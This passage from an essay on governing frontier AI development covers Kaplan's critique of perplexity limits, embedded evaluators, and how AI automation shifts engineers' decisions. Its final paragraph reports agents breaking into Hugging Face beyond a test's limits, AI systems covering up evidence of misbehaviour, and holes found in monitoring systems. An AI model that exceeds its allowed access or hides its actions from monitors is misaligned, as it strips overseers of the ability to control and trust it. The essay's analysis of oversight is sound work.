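On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards the attempts that succeed. This can make a model much better at writing programs or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could stop just above the perplexity limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so the rule would affect how companies raise capabilities more than how quickly they raise them.

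A better measure might combine perplexity with the computing power used in training and scores on difficult tasks, though a company can also train towards a known test. Whatever the measure, rivals would want proof that everyone was complying, and Amodei's September essay presented embedded evaluators as the way to provide it. METR would then be helping to enforce a common limit, and its staff would be more like treaty inspectors than scholars practising modulation. The companies would also have to address competition law, which an OpenAI signer of the July letter raised as an obstacle, and find a way to include developers who are only months behind.

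### When AI makes the small decisions

Midstream modulation depends on a person who makes many small technical decisions and can learn to make them differently, but that person is doing less of the work each year. Amodei estimates in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the biggest AI developers, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in progress to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, and was twice as fast with it.

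Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or the first used a stricter test.

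The 88 per cent figure is reassuring only if the steering is substantial, and "steer or contribute" could cover anything from redesigning a program to typing a sentence. An engineer who used to write ten code changes in a 40-hour week might now direct agents that produce fifty. The engineer still steers every change, but has 48 minutes for each instead of four hours. Much of what the decision protocol used to bring out, such as irritation with a messy catalyst, came from spending a long time on one problem.

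The engineer still makes decisions, but more general ones. In the hospital X-ray example, an engineer might tell an agent to make the alarm as accurate as possible. The agent would set the threshold at 0.7, and the hospital would miss 80 urgent cases. The engineer chose the goal, the agent chose the threshold, and the company that trained the agent influenced whether it would mention the missed patients. An embedded scholar who talked only to the engineer would hear about the request for accuracy but might never learn that the agent had to choose a threshold.

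People may also stop thinking of themselves as decision-makers. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur* describes an Anthropic employee who felt, even on good days, that automation meant nothing they did mattered. The director of Conley's genetics laboratory similarly claimed not to make decisions and turned out to be mistaken, but the Anthropic employee may be partly right.

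Automation could also remove an old weakness of modulation, which is that a scholar can influence only a few researchers at a time. A company can send every copy of an agent an instruction to consider the people affected and to offer alternatives before choosing, all in an afternoon. It could test the instruction fairly easily by giving the same thousand tasks to agents with and without the protocol's four questions and comparing the results, a kind of comparison the laboratory studies lacked. But a badly chosen instruction would also reach every copy, and whoever writes the instructions would hold a power that many laboratory researchers used to share.

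An agent may also list the right considerations but act on different ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information they needed for a task, and the limits of the test environment did not stop them. In October METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as carefully as their most important security systems. A scholar in Delft could learn something by asking a student why he had chosen the mouse gene, but would have to check an agent's answer against records of what it did. That check would rely on monitoring systems in which METR's testers found new holes within three weeks.
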